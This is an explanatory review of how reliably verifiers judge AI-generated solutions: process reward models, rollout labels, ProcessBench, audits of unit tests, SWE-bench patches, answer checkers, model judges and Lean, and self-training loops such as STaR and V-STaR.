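Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a generator and an answer checker. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it several times, and checked the final answers. Each completion is called a rollout. If c of n rollouts reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

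soft label = c/n

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

Wang, Li and colleagues used eight rollouts per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without any annotators. With 256 samples from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, best-of-N scored 44.5% on MATH with the resulting process reward model and 40.4% with an outcome reward model, while a majority vote scored 39.4%. The process reward model also outperformed one trained on PRM800K. The researchers suggest that this was because PRM800K was a quarter of the size and its solutions came from GPT-4, not from the kind of model they were testing.

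But a rollout label measures whether a model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. Suppose we label sample H this way. After step 1, a model that makes no other errors gets 34 + 20 − 12 = 42, so most rollouts fail. If one of the eight rollouts recounts the multiples of 3 or makes an error that cancels the first, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1. After step 2, the two errors have already cancelled, so every rollout that makes no further errors reaches 41, and the second miscount gets a soft label of 1.

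More rollouts can make hard labels worse, because a step is labelled correct if even one rollout from it succeeds. If a model recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 19% with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. Wang, Li and colleagues compared hard labels with their own labels for 160 GSM8K steps and found that agreement was 86% with four rollouts and fell with more. On hard problems, sound steps are often labelled wrong. If a model can finish correctly from a sound step only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts fail and the step gets a hard label of 0.

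Soft labels avoid the first issue, since more rollouts only make them more precise, but they give low scores to sound steps on hard problems.

### High best-of-N scores without finding the errors

Wang, Li and colleagues, like Lightman and colleagues, judged process reward models by best-of-N accuracy, grading the selected solutions by their final answers. Rejecting a solution like H does not raise a verifier's score on this measure, and may lower it if the verifier then picks a solution with a wrong answer.

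*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests the ability to find errors. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training checked 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, and marked the first wrong step in each or recorded that there was none. A verifier has to do the same. The verifier's score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero.

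In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench F1 for 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on different labels. The accuracy is averaged over seven sets of problems, and the F1 is averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1 |
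|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite order on the two measures. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 would have chosen the rollout labels, which produced a much worse error finder than the human labels did. But the best-of-8 differences are small, and a majority vote scored 66.2, higher than any of the four. The human labels also covered different solutions from the rollout and judge labels, so only the comparison between rollouts and the model judge uses the same solutions.

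The problem is clearer with two 72-billion-parameter models from the same group, whose best-of-8 scores barely reflected how well they located errors. The outcome reward model scored 68.9 on best-of-8 and the process reward model 69.3, but their F1 scores for locating errors were 38.9 and 78.3.

Some process reward models seem to have become outcome reward models in practice. In four openly available ones, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so the answer strongly affects the solution's total score, whether developers multiply the step scores or take the minimum. For models trained on rollout labels, best-of-N worked better with the last step's score alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that this score already estimates the chance of a right answer, so combining it with earlier estimates of the same thing adds little.

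The weakness is clearest on solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. ProcessBench has 259 of these from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. A reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in 1.2% of them, while one trained from the same starting model on PRM800K located it in 28.2%.

Zhang and colleagues then combined two imperfect sources of labels, keeping a solution for training only if the rollouts and a model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on that 40% found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model used the same filter on a larger dataset. It located the error in 56.0% of the 259 solutions and beat the majority vote on best-of-8 by 1.4 points.

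Newer methods have not removed the need for step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) proposes a method that scored higher on ProcessBench than a reward model trained on ordinary step labels in the same setup. But the 2025 Qwen process reward model, which was trained on much more step-level data, had the best overall score, and a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low.

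### How often right answers hide wrong reasoning

On easy problems, solutions that reach the right answer rarely contain flawed reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 right-answer GSM8K solutions by hand and found over 90% of them sound, and the annotators for ProcessBench found errors in only 3.5% of the ones they checked. The proportion of right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning rises steeply on harder problems.

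| Problem set | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH, competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench, Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, Olympiad | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues found the same rise for every model that wrote solutions, so it doesn't come from a single error-prone model. The models were openly available and dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The annotators also counted missing justifications as errors, which matters more in an Olympiad solution than in a simple arithmetic problem. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because they could not agree on them.

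If these rates held in training data, half the solutions that an outcome reward model for Omni-MATH learned to treat as good would be flawed. On GSM8K, few would be. This may be why outcome labels worked so well on GSM8K for Uesato and colleagues but less well on MATH.

The gap persisted in stronger models from 2025, but its size varied widely. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former Olympiad contestants and national finalists grade more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. On 112 competition problems with a final answer, they checked whether solutions that reached the correct answer were also valid proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

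Researchers can also train a verifier on human grades for whole proofs, without step labels. Dekoninck and colleagues used such grades as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter judge, whose accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. The best judge, GPT-5, reached 89.3% with one verdict per proof. Two human graders agreed with each other on 90.4% of proofs, so the best models were close to the limit of what these labels can measure. The training and test proofs came from the same collection, which probably inflates the smaller judge's accuracy.

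Selection helped with proofs too, especially when the judge compared them in pairs. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 60 problems and then judged them itself. Picking one at random would have given a valid proof 26% of the time. Accepting or scoring each proof separately raised this to at most 36%, while a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%.

### What final-answer labels cannot teach

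Verifiers can also be used in refinement loops, where the verifier judges an attempt and explains what is wrong, and the generator then tries again. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, point out that a verifier can learn from final-answer labels that an attempt failed, but not which step was wrong, such as one that misses a boundary case or applies a lemma where its conditions don't hold.

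According to Wu and Raghunathan, the DeepSeekMath-V2 project dealt with this by training a second judge on human feedback to grade the first judge's critiques. Their own method needs reference solutions but no human grading. It uses one model in two roles:

1. The teacher reads the problem, the generator's attempt and a reference solution, and writes a verdict with feedback.
2. The student reads only the problem and the attempt, and does the same.
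3. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's, and also rewards the student for correct verdicts.

Only the student is needed at test time. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, on maths problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. After up to 20 rounds of refinement, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On problems that the generator had failed in all 32 initial attempts, the trained verifier roughly doubled accuracy, to 5.5%. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts, which requires only final-answer labels, helped only slightly.

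In another experiment, Wu and Raghunathan gave the generator a perfect verdict in every round, so the verifier contributed only its comments. The untrained verifier's comments raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a generic message that the solution seemed incorrect, and the trained verifier's comments raised it by a further 3.2 points. Even a perfect answer checker could not have produced these gains, because they came from information about what had gone wrong.

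The method assumes that a model finds errors more easily when it has a reference solution. Dekoninck and colleagues tested a similar assumption and found little benefit. Giving judges the official solution changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But most of the judges were much stronger than Qwen3-8B, and the researchers measured only whether a judge's verdict on a proof was right, not whether the judge had found the mistake. A model with 8 billion parameters gained the most, so a reference may help mainly when the verifier could not have solved the problem itself.

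Wu and Raghunathan counted a refined solution as a success if its final answer was right. Their results show that better feedback leads to more right answers on hard problems. But ProcessBench found that hard problems are where a right answer is least reliable as a sign of sound reasoning.

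## Audits of unit tests, answer checkers and model judges

In most of the experiments so far, an answer checker or a test suite decided which solutions counted as correct, but these verifiers make mistakes too. An audit measures the mistakes by checking solutions the verifier accepted or rejected against a more reliable judge, such as a longer test suite, a better answer checker or a group of people.

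What an audit can measure depends on which solutions the auditors recheck. Suppose a verifier sees 1,000 solutions, 200 of them correct, and accepts 180 of the correct ones and 80 of the wrong ones. Auditors who recheck everything it accepted will find that 80 out of 260, or 31%, are wrong. The false positive rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%, and they can't calculate it without also knowing how many wrong solutions the verifier rejected. The 31% also depends on how often the generator is correct. If 800 of the 1,000 solutions had been correct, the same verifier would have accepted 720 correct ones and 20 wrong ones, and only 2.7% of the accepted solutions would be wrong. Published audits report both kinds of figure, sometimes under the same name, "false positive rate".

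### Programs that pass weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan audited the unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and much longer test suites, which other researchers had already written, as the ground truth. They collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise from each model, then ran the longer suites on the solutions that passed the original tests.

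In one exercise, the task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A solution that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other wrong programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. It came largely from exercises with poor tests: on 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct. Passing solutions that failed the extended tests also followed instructions about naming and comments less often than correct ones did.

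This limits what a weak model can gain from resampling until a solution passes. It can never match one attempt by a strong model if

P_strong(correct) > P_weak(correct | passes the tests)

The left side is the strong model's accuracy with a single attempt. The right side is the share of the weak model's passing solutions that are correct, which is its precision ceiling. Suppose a weak model is right on 30% of attempts and 85% of its passing solutions are correct, while a strong model is right on 88% of first attempts. Resampling can raise the weak model's accuracy to 85% at most, no matter how many attempts it gets. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for this reason. A benchmark that used the original tests for both selection and grading would hide the problem, because every submitted solution would pass.

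The extended tests also contain errors. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP exercises on which every solution that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mostly because of a fault in the extended tests' code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a later inspection of MBPP solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, which found that only about half were really wrong. Correcting for these errors would raise both sides of the inequality, so the size of the gap between models is less certain.

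### When a wrong answer has a cost

A program with a hidden bug may do more harm than no program at all. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct submission a reward of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, and gave 0 if no solution passed within the allowed number of attempts. They subtracted nothing for computation. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison.

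A simple model in the paper's appendix illustrates the calculation. Its parameters were estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of exercises are easy, and each attempt at them has an 87% chance of being right. The other 42% are hard, and each attempt has a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of wrong ones, and the system submits the first solution that passes. These parameters give the following results.

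| Attempts allowed | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Reward, cost 0 | Reward, cost 1 | Reward, cost 2 | Reward, cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.15 | −0.41 |

If wrong submissions carry no penalty, the reward is the share of correct submissions. It rises with more attempts and then levels off, as the success formula predicts for a verifier with a fixed cut-off. With a penalty, further attempts eventually lower the reward. The best choice is two attempts at a penalty of 1, and one attempt at a penalty of 2 or 4. At a penalty of 10, even the first attempt has a negative reward on average, so the system should not try.

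Accepted solutions are wrong more often on later attempts, rising from 16% on the first attempt to 58% on the third, even though each sample is drawn independently. This happens because the system solves most easy exercises on the first attempt, so about 97% of the exercises that reach a third attempt are hard. On a hard exercise, an attempt produces an accepted wrong solution 22% of the time and a correct one only 13% of the time.

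For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong submissions rose slowly with more attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher when a wrong submission did little harm. The researchers found no explanation for the difference between families. They also had no evidence about how much harm a wrong program does in real use, which probably varies a great deal between a throwaway script and security software.

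### The same tests with a stronger generator

In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed the solutions that Stroebl and colleagues had released and found a seemingly opposite result. The HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. More accurate models tended to have a larger share of their wrong solutions accepted, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. The order was the same for the public tests of CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems.

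The two studies measured different things, although Iyengar calls this a replication. Stroebl and colleagues plotted the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that the tests accepted, which rises. Both can happen because a strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, perhaps because they are nearly right, but it writes far fewer of them. If the weak model solves 10% of exercises and the strong one 87%, then with false positive rates of 1.5% and 31%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, against 4% of the strong model's.

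Iyengar's comparison of two Llama models showed that resetting a reward model's cut-off for each generator removes this effect. A test suite returns only pass or fail, so it has no cut-off to reset, and the developer has to write better tests instead.

### Patches for real software

HumanEval exercises are a few lines long. In SWE-bench, a system must fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects by editing the projects' code. Most audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts screened to remove faulty ones. The developers who originally fixed each problem wrote its tests to check their own fix, not to distinguish every correct fix from every wrong one.

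*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can break something else unnoticed. One patch for the mathematics library SymPy passed even though it removed an error that should still appear when a point has an imaginary coordinate.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts from an audit of 877 patches that three systems had produced and a benchmark had accepted. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. A tool called PatchDiff then generated tests on which 260 patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Of these, 215 had passed all of the developers' tests.

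A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is not always wrong, since the fix may do things that nobody asked for. People examined 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to strengthen the tests in two stages:

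1. The model writes tests for lines of code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run.
2. The model writes versions of the fix that look plausible but are wrong. If one passes, the model writes a new test to reject it.

The second stage also loosens tests that reject a version the model judges equivalent to the original fix. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously accepted patches from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard (2,184 of 11,041). The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell from first place to fifth. In one task, for the web framework Django, a fix had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion had passed.

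The 19.8% is the rate at which new tests rejected patches, not a rate of confirmed errors. People classified only 100 of the rejected patches by hand. According to Wu and colleagues, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found new tests tied to details of the developers' fix in 53 of them, which it revised or removed.

A newly reported problem has no tests for its fix yet, so a system asked to fix it often writes its own. These tests may be based on the same misreading of the problem as a bad patch. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with 449 tasks in which 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed model-written tests, but 50 of those failed hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. When the models could revise their patches using the results of the model-written tests, 22 more patches passed those tests for each model. For Claude, this increase consisted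 of 14 more patches that failed the hidden tests and 8 more that passed them. For GPT-4o, the increases were 13 and 9.

A common standard for such tests is that they fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. In a benchmark of 619 tasks that Wu and colleagues describe, the best-performing setup met that standard on 59.3% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong on only 9.2%. Those labels came from the benchmarks' own tests, so any mistakes in the benchmarks' tests could affect the 9.2% figure.

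### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues checked the tests from their repeated-sampling experiments. In SWE-bench Lite, an easier-to-run subset of SWE-bench, 11.3% of problems had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same code. Some of these tests occasionally failed the developers' own fix. In two problems, a patch that left the items of a Python set unordered passed on some runs and failed on others. Leaving out the affected problems made little difference to the results.

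Flaky tests matter more when a system makes many attempts. If a wrong patch passes on one run in ten, the chance that at least one of 20 such patches passes is 88%.

CodeContests has a different fault, which is that its tests can reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed. Some problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. For others, a program created test inputs by altering existing ones, and some of the new inputs break the problem's rules, for instance by including a zero where the description requires a positive number.

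False rejections usually do less harm to resampling than false acceptances, because the system can draw another sample. But drawing more samples doesn't help much if the tests reject almost every correct solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. In another task, the tests cover three separate problems but the description mentions only one.

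OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the task description didn't mention. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

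Such tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that was missing from the task description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that had never seen those notes could have failed the tests with an equally good fix.

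OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the advice after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the first review. Neither review covered tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so both would have missed any faults there.

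Stricter tests catch more wrong patches but may also reject more correct ones. Telling the two apart requires a judgement about what the program should do, and people do not always agree on that. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one, and all five agreed on only 118 patches.

### Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting

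An answer checker has an easier task, because it compares two final answers. The main risk is that it rejects a correct answer written in another form. According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers for maths accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they accept 35–58% of correct answers.

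A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of program. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In another configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats the checker was supposed to handle. Errors in finding the answer in the response can by themselves change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

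Gupta and Joshi also report an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This percentage also depends on how many wrong answers the generator produces, so it isn't the share of correct responses that the checker rejected. If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and all wrong ones, about 38% of its rejections would be mistakes with a generator that is right 86% of the time, but only 9% would be with a generator that is right half the time.

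False acceptances are rare but do occur. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, which is what a tolerance of 0.01% would allow.

A comparison program can't help if the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. Brown and colleagues found a GSM8K problem whose listed answer is wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so all of them were marked wrong. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave it in some of its samples, which were marked correct.

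### Model judges mostly err by accepting

A model judge can recognise a correct answer in an unusual format, but it is more likely to approve a wrong one. The table gives the rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey and those Iyengar calculated for a randomly chosen member of the eight-judge panel described earlier.

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
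| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Random one of eight judges, MATH-500 | 50.7% | 6.9% |
| Weak judge, medical marking criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge, science marking criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| AceMath-7B reward model with a cut-off | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The first two rows come from the same study. The others used different responses, and the two rows on marking criteria count verdicts on single criteria. The AceMath reward model is an exception to the general pattern, but it was tested on wrong responses that researchers made by corrupting solutions, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

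A false positive rate of 33.6% removes most of a verifier's value when correct answers are rare. If a generator is right 20% of the time, a random choice among the solutions this judge accepts would be right 38% of the time. With the rule-based checker, the choice would always be right, but that checker requires the reference answer.

Judges are also least reliable on the hardest problems, where developers most need them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a judge without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. As the generator became stronger, the share of wrong responses that the judge accepted rose from 32% to 83%. This trend is in the same direction as Iyengar's result for unit tests.

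Some judges accept responses that contain no solution, and larger judges are not reliably safer. Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In another study in the survey, the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

A judge's false rejections matter most when there is only one attempt. Iyengar examined a judge of patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one patch per task and no judge, the system solved 32.5% of tasks. Submitting the patch only if the judge gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected 23% of the correct patches. The best plan was to use no judge with one patch, a lenient cut-off with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

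### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, avoids the false positives of tests and judges. But it establishes only that the formal statement is true. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check the translation because it has no access to the original.

A bad translation into Lean can make a problem too easy or impossible. If an error produces contradictory assumptions, such as x > 5 and x < 3, any conclusion follows from them, so a valid proof establishes nothing about the intended problem. Other errors come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose the problem is to prove that x − 5 = 0 has exactly one solution. If the translator declares x to be a natural number, every value from 0 to 5 satisfies the equation, so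 no proof exists.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were empty, which inflated scores, and others were unprovable, which lowered them. The audit also found loopholes in the programs that run the benchmarks. These programs surround Lean's kernel but don't share its guarantees. Automatic translation into Lean adds more errors. In a system that translated answers and then tried to prove them, 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct.

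The risk is smaller when the statement is short and many experts can read it, as with the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the 17-million-line Lean proof as correct.

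## Repeated rounds of sampling, filtering and retraining

When a developer trains on a wrong program that passed a weak test suite, the generator learns to write more programs like it, and those become candidates in the next round. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The generator writes several solutions to each training problem.
2. The verifier checks them, and the developer keeps the ones it accepts.
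3. The developer fine-tunes the generator on the kept solutions.
4. The new generator writes the solutions for the next round.

### How many wrong solutions get through

The share of kept solutions that are wrong is one minus the precision ceiling. For a problem with solve rate p, and a verifier with true positive rate τ and false positive rate f, it is

wrong share = f(1 − p) / (τp + f(1 − p))

The table gives this share for a verifier that accepts every correct solution (τ = 1).

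| Solve rate p | Wrong share, f = 1% | Wrong share, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 66% |
| 0.02 | 33% | 83% |

The share of wrong solutions in the whole training set also depends on how many solutions the developer keeps per problem. Suppose half of 1,000 problems have a solve rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.02, the generator writes 16 solutions to each, and f is 1%. If the developer keeps every accepted solution, 2.8% of the set is wrong, because most of the set comes from the easy problems. Keeping only one accepted solution per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate, raises the wrong share to 9.8%.

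The benefit of later rounds depends on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. Suppose p = 0.2, f = 10%, and fine-tuning reproduces the kept set perfectly, so that the second generator is right 71% of the time. If the verifier's mistakes were independent from round to round, a second round would raise this to 96%. But a test suite usually gives the same verdict on the same program. The second generator then writes only the kinds of solution that the suite has already accepted, so the second filter removes nothing and 29% of the solutions stay wrong.

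### STaR and V-STaR

Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early version of the loop, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop as follows. In each round, the model writes one solution per problem, the solutions are checked against an answer key or a set of test cases, and the model trains on the correct ones. The wrong solutions, which are the majority on hard problems, go unused.

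V-STaR trains a verifier on the generator's incorrect solutions as well as its correct ones. In each of three rounds, the generator writes 16 solutions per problem. The correct ones go into the generator's training data, and all of them go into the verifier's, labeled as correct or incorrect. Each new generator starts from the original pretrained model and trains on all the generator data collected so far.

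The verifier learns from pairs of one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability that the verifier assigns to the correct solution relative to the wrong one. At test time, the verifier's score for a solution is the probability it assigns to that solution.

V-STaR was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on maths and 4 to 12 points more accurate on code, using Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Part of its lead over STaR comes from extra computation at test time, since V-STaR picked the best of 64 candidates and STaR gave a single answer. The comparison with a one-round version of V-STaR is fairer, because both versions used 48 training samples per problem and chose among 64 candidates. The version that spread those samples over three rounds of 16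 did better than the one that drew all 48 at once.

On the code exercises in MBPP, the verifier improved more from round to round than the generator did, and a fourth round added only 0.3 points. Hosseini and colleagues also used the verifier inside the loop to choose the best 8 of up to 64 correct solutions for further training, but this brought no substantial gain.

### The generation-verification gap

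V-STaR had an answer key in every round. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied what a model can gain when it must judge its own solutions. Their central measure is the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the solutions kept − accuracy of all solutions

This is nearly the same as the verifier gain of Lu and colleagues. In the opening example, a cut-off of 0.45 raises accuracy from 25% to 40%, so the gap is 15 points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, which is the 75 points between 25% and 100%, giving 20%.

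The researchers drew 128 solutions per question from models without instruction training and asked the verifier for one verdict on each. The table shows the gap in points on GSM8K for Qwen2 models, using the probability that the verifier assigned to the word "Correct". On the diagonal, each model judged its own solutions.

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
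|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Gains generally increased with verifier size and decreased with generator size. When a model verifies its own solutions, these effects offset each other, so the absolute gap does not grow steadily with model size. The relative gap does grow steadily if the model reasons before giving a score from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, with a different slope for each model family. The smallest models gained little or nothing with most verification methods.

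On factual questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. Qwen2 models answered between 7% and 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering answers by the models' own verdicts changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, only models with 70 billion or more parameters gained anything from filtering, even though checking a grid is much easier than filling one. Qwen2-72B's accuracy rose from 9% to about 26%. The researchers suggest that the smaller models' training data included examples of checking solutions to maths problems, but not Sudoku grids.

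On GSM8K, repeating the loop reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap, but only because they learned to put their answers in the required format.

Over the same rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's coverage rose for small numbers of samples and fell for large ones. The model became more reliable on problems it often solved but lost some of its rare correct solutions. Song and colleagues think it may have failed to identify these as correct and so converged on wrong answers. The idealised loop with a repetitive verifier stops improving in a similar way, because the generator soon produces only solutions the verifier already accepts.

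### Solutions found only after many attempts

Drawing more samples per problem brings harder problems into the training set, and these are the ones with the highest wrong share. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, make this precise for a problem whose first accepted solution appears on attempt N. They estimate its acceptance rate as 1/N and assume that the verifier accepts every correct solution. The estimated solve rate is then

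p = (1/N − f) / (1 − f), or 0 if this is negative

The formula for the wrong share then becomes f(N − 1)/(1 − f), capped at 1. With f = 5%, the accepted solution has a 5% chance of being wrong if it took two attempts, 37% if eight and 79% if sixteen. With twenty or more attempts, the verifier's mistakes alone would explain the acceptance.

To test the prediction, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per problem and checked the final answers with a program. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematicians with doctorates rechecked 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group each came from. Two model judges checked 1,000 per group.

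| Attempts needed | Wrong according to mathematicians | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

A difference in criteria may explain why these rates look incompatible with the audits in which answer checkers were right at least 99% of the time when they accepted. Those audits checked whether two answers matched. The model judges here also had to reject right answers that were reached by unsound reasoning, and the mathematicians probably did the same, although Rao and colleagues don't state their criterion. Much of the table may therefore reflect the flawed reasoning behind right answers that ProcessBench found on hard problems.

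The increase between the first and last groups is too large to be chance, but much slower than the formula implies. If f is set to match the 28% in the first group, the formula predicts at least 56% for the second and 100% for the third. One reason is that a problem first solved on the fifth attempt may have a solve rate well above one in five, with the earlier attempts having failed by chance.

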